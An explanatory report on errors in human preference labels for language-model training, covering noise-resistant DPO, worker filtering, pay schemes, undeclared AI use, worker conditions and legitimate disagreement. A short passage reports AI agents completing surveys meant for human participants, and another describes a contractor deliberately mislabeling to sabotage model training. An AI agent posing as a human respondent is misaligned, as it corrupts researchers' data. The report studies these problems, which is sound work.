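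A low rate of label errors did fairly little harm. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

In the worked example, removing workers who score below the pass mark of 13 reduces the share of wrong labels from 32.5% to 26.5%. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this would improve the trained model by a few percentage points, before accounting for the effect of having fewer labels. The same filtering would help much more in a project where 45% of the labels were wrong.

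It is hard to know where a real project stands on this curve. Gao and colleagues cite research in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' labels on one benchmark disagreed with expert labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from low to nearly 50%. At 50%, the labels would be no better than coin flips, so the highest estimates probably include many close calls counted as mistakes.

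More recent experiments used larger models and found a similar decline. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) took Anthropic's helpfulness data and a set of Reddit summaries, and reversed 20% or 40% of the human labels at random. GPT-5 judged how often each trained model beat its starting version. The table compares ordinary DPO with a version that the researchers designed to resist wrong labels:

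| Model and task | Training method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | Resistant version | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Resistant version | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
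| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Resistant version | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Resistant version | 84.6% | 83.0% | 71.3% |

A guess is right half the time, so replacing 40% of labels with guesses does about as much damage as reversing 20%. Thirty guessers among 100 workers are therefore equivalent to reversing 15% of the labels. In these experiments, ordinary DPO lost between 5.0 and 8.5 points when 20% of labels were reversed, so it might lose four to six at 15%. A developer could gain roughly that much by replacing all 30 guessers with careful workers.

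Changing the training method made a bigger difference. Even with no labels reversed, the resistant version beat ordinary DPO by 5 to 14 points. Some of that advantage may have little to do with wrong labels, since several other variants also did much better than ordinary DPO on the Llama summaries.

### How training can resist wrong labels

Because ordinary training makes its largest corrections for unexpected labels, careless mistakes have a lot of influence. The resistant method reduces this influence by changing the quantity that training minimizes. Let Δ be the score of the response the worker chose minus the score of the other one, and let f be the share of labels that the developer thinks are reversed. The new quantity is

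$$-\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+k}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad k=\frac{f}{1-f}$$

If f is zero, the new method is the same as ordinary training. Suppose f is 20% and the model scores the worker's choice five points below the other response, so under the model the label is almost certainly wrong. Ordinary training makes a correction of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, while the new method makes a correction of 0.02. When the two responses have equal scores, the correction is 0.5 in ordinary training and 0.3 in the new method. The new method therefore concentrates training on comparisons where the two scores are close.

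The method also gives little weight to correct labels when the model is confidently wrong. If the model scores a fluent response with an invented citation far above the alternative, the label of a careful worker who noticed the problem will have almost no effect. The method can also exaggerate a majority, because it can't distinguish errors from honest disagreement. If 70% of careful workers prefer response A and no labels are reversed, a model trained with f set to 20% would learn that 83% prefer it.

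Real mistakes are also less random than those in most of these experiments. People are more likely to choose the wrong response when a comparison is difficult, and they may share habits such as favoring longer responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label reversals that were more likely for some comparisons than for others. Ordinary DPO again got worse quickly as the share of reversed labels grew, while methods designed to resist errors got worse more slowly. The researchers' own method, which estimates how likely each label is to be reversed, performed best and also detected the relationship between length and errors that they had built into the data.

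### Removing labels or removing workers

A developer can also look for individual labels that seem wrong, regardless of who produced them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Some used language models or reward models to find doubtful labels, while others selected comparisons by features such as the complexity of the prompt. For each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on four datasets and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

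Training on cleaned data gave a higher average score than training on the original data in only 22 of the 52 combinations of cleaning method and dataset. The method that scored highest on all four datasets removed comparisons when most of six public reward models disagreed with the label. The final scoring also used a reward model, which may have favored this method.

Removing doubtful comparisons gave a higher score than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 direct tests. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing comparisons by majority vote raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5 and reversing their labels lowered it to 3.2. A developer should therefore be cautious about reversing the labels of a worker who scores below 50%. If that worker was guessing and unlucky, the reversed labels are no better than the originals, and a developer who believes they are accurate may give them too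 much weight.

Filtering labels works poorly against errors from careless workers. Gao and colleagues tested a filter that kept only comparisons with a clear winner according to the reward model whose preferences were treated as correct. The filter helped when errors were concentrated among close comparisons, even though the most useful setting discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were reversed completely at random, because these errors were just as common among clear comparisons. Extremely strict filtering made the trained model worse in every case.

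A worker who labels comparisons by flipping a coin makes random errors. The content of a comparison gives no clue that the worker was guessing, but the worker's record on other comparisons does. Filtering workers can therefore catch errors that filtering comparisons by their content misses. Filtering comparisons can also catch errors that filtering workers misses, since a worker with an excellent record will still mislabel some difficult comparisons.

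Cai and Li directly tested how removing whole users affects a trained model, but their users were simulated. Each of the 400 users labeled 50 comparisons, using a reward model's choices when paying attention and choosing at random otherwise. The researchers ranked the users by estimated attentiveness, dropped the bottom fifth, and trained a language model on the remaining labels.

Filtering raised the win rate against the starting model by one to six percentage points in all four main tests. In one test, 80% of the users were almost always attentive and the rest rarely were. The win rate there rose from 63% to 67%, even though the model had a fifth less training data.

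Another experiment helps explain why. When the two responses came from models of very different quality, the researchers could estimate attentiveness well, and filtering raised the win rate from 58% to 64%. When both came from the same model, the researchers could not tell from the choices who was attentive, so the filter removed users more or less at random and the win rate stayed at 59%. Filtering by users' true attentiveness raised the win rate to 67% in both cases. The improvement therefore came from removing inattentive users, and more accurate attentiveness scores would have made filtering more effective.

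Simulated users are easier to filter than real ones. Their errors were random and unrelated to the difficulty of the comparison, and filtering out whole users should work best under those conditions. Attentive users' preferences all came from the same reward model, so the filter could not remove anyone for having unusual tastes.

The other training experiments described here changed or removed individual labels, so they provide only indirect evidence about removing workers. Developers also can't judge a worker by the final model's quality. As Liu and colleagues point out, companies pool each worker's labels with many others' and often with AI-generated data, which makes it nearly impossible to trace an improvement or a failure to one person.

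A large labeling project could still test its filtering policy as a whole by training three models. The first would be trained on every label, the second on only the labels from workers who passed the test, and the third on the same number of labels as the second, but from workers chosen at random. Comparing the first two models would show whether filtering helped despite the lost data, and comparing the last two would show whether the test had selected better workers.

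## Paying and checking workers during the project

An entry test measures how well people work when they know that the job depends on it. Their work can get worse afterward. Long sessions tire people, so *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* limited each crowdworker to 20 texts per paper. Standards can also drift, for example when someone who used to check every citation begins to trust answers that merely look well sourced. Workers may also come to recognize benchmark items, so their scores on those items stay high while their ordinary labels get worse.

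A worker's tasks can also change during a project. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. In the survey, 46% said that several times a week or more they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. One woman who had learned to judge chatbot answers for accuracy and tone began receiving different work every day, without warning. An entry test on chatbot answers could not have predicted how well she would do the new work.

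Waiting until the end to check the work is expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, and the researchers had to disregard the answers from 23 of the 41 workers. The researchers still had to pay all 41, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33 instead of $40.98.

### Checks that run every week

Suppose a worker does 1,000 comparisons a week, and 50 of them are hidden benchmark items with clear answers. A careful worker gets 95% of these right. If the developer flags every worker who misses seven or more of the 50, it will catch about 90% of those whose accuracy has slipped to 80%. It will also flag about 1% of careful workers each week by chance, or about 7% at least once over six weeks. The developer should therefore look more closely at a flagged worker's labels before taking work away. The benchmark items use 5% of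 the labeling budget, and experts have to keep writing new ones.

Quick feedback keeps a worker from repeating the same mistake many times. Like retraining, it does little for someone who is guessing to save time. But explaining a missed benchmark item reveals the item, so the developer has to either retire it or describe the type of mistake without showing the comparison.

Written reasons are useful in a pilot, and they may also make workers more careful during the project. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. In one version, workers also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support each judgment. Labels from that version were more accurate, even when the researchers ignored the copied sentences. Workers who must give evidence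 have to look for it first, and finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer may take as much work as doing the job properly.

Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average with the excerpt and 27 without. The difference may not be this small for everyone, since people who stay for 20 tasks probably find the work easy. Kutlu and colleagues describe an earlier study of film reviews in which marking the supporting phrases doubled the time.

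In preference labeling, the developer could ask workers for the passage that decided their choice. Even if this doubled the time for a comparison, asking in one comparison out of ten would add only 10% to the total labeling time. The request should appear after the worker has chosen, so that workers don't know in advance which choices they will have to justify. But Kutlu and colleagues asked for an excerpt every time, so their result doesn't establish that occasional requests have the same effect.

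Time records are easy to collect and reveal the most obvious cases of careless work. Someone who judges two 500-word responses in eight seconds has not read them. But speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a worker can often reject a bad response without finishing it, and slowness is even weaker evidence that a worker read carefully.

Human review can catch workers who read carefully but judge badly, whom the cheaper checks often miss. It also costs the most, and grading every worker reliably could take hundreds of comparisons per worker. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on workers flagged by the other checks and add a small random sample from everyone else. Kutlu and colleagues reduced the cost by having a second worker confirm or correct each label using the first worker's excerpt. This is riskier for preference labels, because an excerpt that supports the choice may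 leave out a serious error elsewhere in the same response.

### A bonus or pay that rises with quality

Checks have more effect when pay depends on them. At a flat rate per comparison, a worker earns the most by working quickly, and the developer can't see how much care went into a label. Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which a principal hires an agent whose effort it can't observe. Liu and colleagues applied such a model to labeling in the paper that introduced the effort rate, and extended it in their follow-up on golden questions.

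The developer first announces how pay will depend on n monitored items, which can be benchmark items or repeated comparisons. The worker then chooses whatever effort rate η is best for them. If the worker receives pay w, the two sides end up with

$$\text{worker: } G(w)-E(\eta) \qquad\qquad \text{developer: } \mu(\eta)-w$$

Here G is what the money is worth to the worker, E is the burden of the effort, and μ is what the labels are worth to the developer. In the model, each extra dollar matters slightly less to workers than the one before, which makes them risk-averse. The model also treats each extra unit of effort as at least as burdensome as the one before, so moving from good work to excellent work is at least as hard as moving from poor work to good.

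Suppose a developer monitors 100 of a worker's items and is choosing between two schemes on top of base pay. The first is a $100 bonus for getting at least 80 items right. The second is linear pay, which adds $4 for each right answer above 70 and deducts $4 for each one short of 70.

| Worker's true accuracy | Chance of getting at least 80 right | Average bonus | Average linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
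| 75% | 15% | $15 | $20 |
| 80% | 56% | $56 | $40 |
| 85% | 93% | $93 | $60 |
| 90% | 99.9% | $99.92 | $80 |
| 95% | almost 100% | $100 | $100 |

Under the bonus scheme, improving from 75% to 80% is worth about $41 to the worker, while improving from 90% to 95% is worth eight cents. Suppose the worker values the effort required for the four steps in the table at $5, $10, $15 and $25. With the bonus, the worker stops at 85%, because the next step takes $15 worth of effort and brings in less than $7. With linear pay, every step brings in $20, so the worker continues to 90%.

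A pass mark therefore gives workers a reason to do just enough to pass. Someone comfortably above it can ease off with almost no risk of losing the bonus. Adding monitored items doesn't solve this, because a more precise test lets workers aim closer to the mark. Liu and colleagues show in the golden-question paper that effort moves toward any fixed mark as the number of items grows.

The developer can respond by requiring more right answers for the bonus. If the bonus required 85, the same worker would aim for 90% accuracy, as with linear pay, but would still lose the entire $100 to bad luck about 4% of the time. The standard deviation of the worker's pay would be about $20, compared with $12 under the linear scheme. People who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it, so the added uncertainty raises the developer's costs.

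Liu and colleagues measure how far each scheme leaves the developer from an ideal in which it could observe effort directly. As the number of monitored items grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\ln n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear pay: } \frac{1}{n}$$

Going from 100 items to 400 cuts the shortfall by 75% with linear pay and by about 56% with a bonus. The paper also proves that no other scheme can improve faster than linear pay. These rates measure only how quickly each scheme improves, so we can't tell from them which is better for a worker who sees only 20 items.

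The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions that workers can vary their effort continuously and that they dislike risk. If workers could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, a bonus would approach the best result possible with those levels exponentially fast, because the developer would only have to tell the levels apart. If workers were indifferent to risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with any number of items.

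Neither paper compared the two schemes on real workers. In the golden-question experiment on Prolific, both groups could earn a bonus, so the results don't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The model also leaves out pride in the work. Pay based on repeated comparisons would fully reward a worker who always chose the longer response.

Still, the assumption that workers dislike risk seems realistic. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% of workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. For these workers, a secure hourly rate with a modest linear supplement is probably better than a large bonus that depends on a few items.

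### Undeclared use of AI

Workers can also have a chatbot do the task. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize text, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts*.

In that paper's survey, from July and August 2025, suspected AI use was more than ten times as common on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. The researchers flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something into every open-ended answer, or who admitted using AI. They could not confirm individual cases. None of their 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of Prolific participants in another study said they used language models for open-ended questions. The true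 rate probably varies a lot with the platform and the task.

All of these figures concern written answers. A preference label takes one click, so a worker can copy a comparison into a chatbot and follow its advice without pasting anything back. Most of the signs of chatbot use that researchers look for would be missing. The labels would reflect the chatbot's preferences, and a benchmark of clear items would not detect this, because a good chatbot passes it. Items that experts can judge but chatbots often get wrong would be more useful for catching this.

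Some people who use AI for writing seem to answer other questions carelessly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. In a labeling project, a fluent written reason is therefore poor evidence that the worker chose carefully.

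Speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use. Of 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use in their crowdsourced data, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign. But in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users were slower than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though chance could explain the difference.

Employers still dismiss people on such evidence. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

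According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation or very fast work. The advice about detectors is sound. Suppose 80 of 1,000 workers use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 64 people correctly and 46 wrongly, so about four in ten accusations would be false. People's suspicions can be just as unreliable, and nobody seems to have measured how often these reviewers are right.

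Attempts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* asked Prolific participants not to use AI, and the share flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero. Each group had only 50 people, so the drop could easily be chance, but the request is easy to make. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of the responses were then low quality, such as answers of "yes" to open-ended questions.

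The request may also stop some AI agents that fill out web pages. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 surveys without the request and none of 30 with it. Perplexity's agent still completed seven of 30 with the request.

### Deliberately bad labels

Some workers damage the data on purpose. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or intentionally picked the worst response. They wanted to sabotage the models' training, but doubted it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

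That doubt is reasonable for a single saboteur. One saboteur among 100 equally productive workers can reverse at most 1% of the labels, and the training experiments in the previous section suggest that this would do little harm. A coordinated group would be a more serious threat because its members could all push the model in the same direction.

Ordinary benchmark items can catch sabotage without any evidence of motive. A worker who picks the worse response in every clear comparison will score close to zero. A worker who does so in a fifth of them and is otherwise careful will score about 77%, the same as one who guesses on 40% of the items. The score can't distinguish these last two workers, but either way the developer has a reason to examine the labels.

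### What workers report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited people for their survey through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent those with complaints. But the reported problems are specific, and several would also make labels worse.

Only 14% of respondents said the criteria for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. Workers who don't know the standard have to guess what the checker wants, and their labels will reflect that guess. One worker described a required accuracy of 97%, based on documents that did not cover the range of AI responses people had to rate. A target that high makes no sense for close comparisons, because even careful people often disagree on them.

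Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents and for 56% of the independent contractors among them. A British worker told AlgorithmWatch that over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work for Outlier and 12 hours of unpaid training. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. Unpaid training harms the data because it gives people a reason to skip the instructions, as with microtasks.

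Time limits may do more direct damage. Of the surveyed workers who had to meet estimated times, more than half felt that these were often too short for accurate work, and more than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. The skipped tasks are presumably the long and difficult ones, which then go to workers who are willing to rush. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that some Outlier projects pay nothing for a task that isn't finished in time. This gives a worker who is running out of time a strong reason to submit a guess.

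Other conditions mainly hurt the workers. For example, only 30% of respondents were paid while waiting for tasks, and it is unclear how unpaid waiting affects the labels.

Suspending workers without explanation hurts both them and the project. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that he had spent about three days comparing answers from two AI models for Outlier. The company then suspended his account for an alleged policy breach, gave him no proper answer when he asked about it, and paid him nothing. With such suspensions, a project may lose a careful worker by mistake or fail to learn whether its instructions caused the worker's errors.

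### What an appeal adds

An appeal lets a worker challenge a check that may be wrong. A business expert who worked for Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without expertise had marked down their work. Managers often preferred to have workers raise their averages with more good work than to deal with an appeal. Another former Outlier worker lost access to their account for three months and received what looked like an automated reply. A manager who knew them finally had the account restored, but a formal process would not depend on knowing the right person.

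Appeals also improve the benchmark. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the labeling platform Figure Eight encouraged its customers to write a reason for each trusted answer and let workers contest it. If several workers successfully challenge the same item, the developer should correct it and recalculate everyone's score. Experts need time to read the appeals, but they don't have to search for the doubtful items themselves.

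Workers flagged for a low benchmark score can appeal by taking a second test. The weekly rule described earlier would wrongly flag about 12 of every 1,000 careful workers each week. Testing each person on another 50 items would cost $10, at 20 cents an item. A careful worker would fail both tests about once in 7,000 times, while someone whose accuracy had fallen to 80% would fail the second test 90% of the time. The developer should keep paying people while it decides their appeals, since most of them may have done nothing wrong.

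An accusation of AI use is harder to resolve, because a chatbot could pass the second test too. The document that Cox obtained also tells reviewers not to explain to workers why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This rule is understandable, but it leaves an innocent worker with no specific evidence to rebut. A short supervised session, in which the worker judges a few new comparisons and explains each choice aloud, would test the accusation without revealing what reviewers look for.

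## When disagreement with the benchmark is not an error

Some appeals will come from workers who read both responses carefully, understood the instructions and still preferred the response that the experts rejected. Removing these workers brings the labels closer to the experts' preferences but doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate.

### Four causes of a mismatch

A worker can miss a benchmark item because of carelessness, a misunderstanding of the instructions, a wrong benchmark label, or a considered judgment that differs from the experts'. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so the developer needs other evidence:

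| Cause | Same comparison, weeks later | Worker's written reason | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Choice often changes | Vague, or doesn't fit the responses | Worker also misses obvious items |
| Misunderstood instructions | Choice stays the same | Applies a rule the instructions don't contain | Worker misses other items that depend on the same rule |
| Wrong benchmark label | Choice stays the same | Points to something the experts overlooked | The best workers miss the item too, and new experts reverse the label |
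| Different judgment | Choice usually stays the same | Accepts the facts and rules but weighs them differently | Other careful workers make the same choice, and new experts split |

Disagreeing with the benchmark on a clear item is stronger evidence of carelessness than disagreeing on a close call. If a worker guesses on 10% of comparisons and otherwise reads carefully, guesses will account for about half of the worker's disagreements on items where 95% of careful readers agree with the benchmark, but only about one in eight on items where 60% do.

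*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, illustrates disagreement about length with a comparison from MultiPref. A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose the instructions tell workers to choose the response that covers more of what the person asked for, but not to favor a response because it is longer. Suppose also that a developer's benchmark favors the long response and a worker chooses the short one.

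If the worker picks the long response when the pair comes up again, gave "better answer" as the reason, and has missed several obvious items, they were probably careless. If the reason was "we aren't supposed to reward length", they probably misread a rule against favoring long answers as a rule to favor short ones.

The worker might instead write that the user asked for a choice between gold and silver, and that the long response doesn't help the user choose. If new experts judge the pair without seeing the old label and agree with the worker, the benchmark is probably wrong. If the experts split, and other reliable workers also prefer the short response, the developer should keep the worker's label and drop the item from the benchmark. With only three experts, it may be impossible to tell a wrong label from a real difference in judgment.

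### Asking people to review their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to separate mistakes from reasoned disagreement. Four people read 500 pairs of texts and decided whether the first text made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label per pair and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, each person reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

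In one pair, the first text said newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said they could cost as much as $5. One person marked the second as true, apparently after misreading cents as dollars. In the review, everyone rejected the written explanation for that label, including the person who wrote it.

People upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Removing the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but the average number of different labels per item fell only from about 1.8 to 1.5. Much of the disagreement was therefore not error, though some was. The researchers had drawn their items from a collection chosen for disagreement, so these proportions wouldn't apply to an ordinary labeling job.

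The review took each person about 15 hours, on top of 26 hours for the original labels. That is too slow for every comparison, but a developer could use the method on items where good workers keep disagreeing with the benchmark. The review is better at finding slips than misunderstandings, because a worker who has misread a rule will probably still accept a reason based on that misreading.

### Disagreement that follows a pattern

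Zhang and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in two preference datasets with several labels per comparison. Even without counting cases in which everyone had declared a tie or expressed only a slight preference, they found that workers disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

The researchers read samples of these disagreements and listed possible causes, often more than one per comparison. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. In one ambiguous prompt, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

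Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from workers' errors, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. Their ten categories of disagreement include errors in the responses but not guessing by workers. Two responses usually differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement, even if both workers chose at random. The study does show that many comparisons leave room for sensible people to disagree.

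In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record differences in people's preferences. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Participants rated responses on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what made a response good. Many chose controversial topics. Even when people had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, they rated the answers differently.

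The ranking of the models also depended on who was rating them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people varied a lot. In the U.S. sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favorite among the four or so they saw, which is well above the 25% expected from random choice but still less than half.

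Later research has found similar variety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses that researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering in English covered only 41% of them. These figures need some care, because each person saw only 20 prompts and random clicking would also have produced a spread of scores around the middle.

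In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, instead of picking a winner. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure is therefore not strong evidence that several answers can be valid.

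Workers' written reasons are more informative, because they can show that people had different standards in mind. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which a person might date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A benchmark that accepts only one date would mark a well-informed worker wrong for giving the other.

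### Labels without a settled preference

People can also disagree with themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't express a stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. People also form opinions on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

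PRISM found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PRISM classifies 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, as reflecting no real preference. In another 14, people seemed to have switched between reasonable standards. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like inattention or confusion.

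These categories are the researchers' interpretations. The 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. PRISM participants also rated opening responses beside those of other models, so a greeting's score may have depended on the other responses on the screen.

The study's most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme, they calculated

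$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of that person's ratings}}$$

The random groups contained as many prompts as the theme. A ratio of 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, and a ratio of 0.5 means they varied half as much.

The researchers then split people at the median ratio. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, based on simulated five-person votes. They also report that filtering shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points. However, their appendix shows that 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves' mean ratings, with the more consistent people giving higher harm ratings. If both halves rated equally often, removing one would shift the overall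 mean by only about 6.6 points.

Some of the inconsistency is clearly noise. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

But the ratio can also penalize people for making sensible distinctions. A question about where a bank's chief executive went to college and one about what personal details a school records about its students might both fall under privacy, but on average people rated the first at 6 and the second at 51. Someone who distinguishes between mild and serious privacy questions will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all as harmful. This could partly explain why the "consistent" people were stricter.

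A developer who filtered out the less consistent half would therefore train a more cautious model, even if nobody intended this. There was no clear gap between consistent and inconsistent people, so the choice of cutoff would affect how cautious the model became. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

### Whose values the benchmark contains

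A benchmark labeled by researchers can change the model's values more directly. Suppose 100 careful workers disagree about whether a chatbot should state an opinion on political questions. Sixty think it should stay neutral, and 40 think it should answer. The developer's researchers agree with the minority, and ten of the benchmark's 40 items depend on this issue. If all the workers match the benchmark on the other 30 items, the majority score 75% and the minority score 100%. A pass mark of 80% then removes everyone in the majority, and the remaining labels on this issue all favor the minority's view.

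The main objection to filtering workers by their agreement with researchers' labels is that the developer appears to learn what people want but has kept only the people who agree with its staff. The concern is realistic because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting InstructGPT workers.

The usual reply is that developers are entitled to decide how their products behave. A company that wants its chatbot to stay neutral on politics doesn't need its contractors' approval, just as a newspaper doesn't let freelancers set its style guide.

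Which argument is stronger depends on why the developer asks workers for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for them. Under "extension", workers apply the developer's judgment to more cases than its staff have time for. Under "evidence", they help establish a fact, which may be about what the public thinks. Under "authority", they have a right to influence the decision because they represent the people it affects.

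A benchmark labeled by the developer's staff is the right standard when workers are meant to apply the developer's own preferences, such as on the chatbot's tone, its formatting, or whether a response follows company policy. For factual questions, such as whether a drug dose is safe, the correct answer doesn't depend on what the staff or most workers believe, so the developer should use relevant experts and check their sources.

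The objection is strongest when the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, or when it claims that the public helped decide how a model handles abortion or religion. As Coyne notes, a developer shouldn't expect workers to agree in these cases. Removing those who disagree with the staff would defeat the purpose of asking them. For the workers' answers to have authority, the workers must also be a random or representative group, and the developer must be willing to be bound by what they say. Ordinary labeling projects rarely meet these conditions.

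One comparison can raise several of these questions. A response about vaccines may contain a false claim, break a formatting rule and sound condescending to some readers. Coyne recommends splitting such judgments into separate dimensions and handling each according to the workers' role.

Even a legitimate standard has to appear in the instructions. If the instructions given to the 100 workers had stated which approach to political questions the developer wanted, the 60 could have applied it without agreeing with it. Without a prescriptive rule, the benchmark measured whether workers shared the researchers' opinion.

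### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to score workers only on items with clear answers, so that someone with unusual tastes can pass as easily as anyone else. However, these scores provide little information about workers' judgment on difficult comparisons.

Clear items protect workers from unfair removal, but a majority vote can still erase their views from the training data. A developer can avoid that by collecting several labels for some comparisons and keeping each one, along with the worker's identity and reason. This costs more per comparison and isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every MultiPref label instead of the majority's choice, the models became less confident overall but still didn't separate divisive comparisons from clear ones. The average predicted probability for the winner fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on comparisons where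 people agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on those most people had called ties.

In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Stating in advance which preference each comparison was about helped avoid this.

Deliberately sampling different groups addresses another problem, which is that some people may never get to label anything. In simulations with PRISM's U.S. data, Kirk and colleagues let various samples of 100 people choose a model for everyone. All-white samples seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average than representative samples did, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white, which the average didn't show.

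The groups a person belongs to are only a rough guide to their views. Lerner and colleagues found that age, politics and education predicted people's judgments about fair content moderation, but a model trained on one group's labels usually predicted that group's judgments no better than models trained on other groups' labels did. For people who belonged to several of the groups, combining the different groups' models with equal weight still worked better than using one model trained on all the labels.

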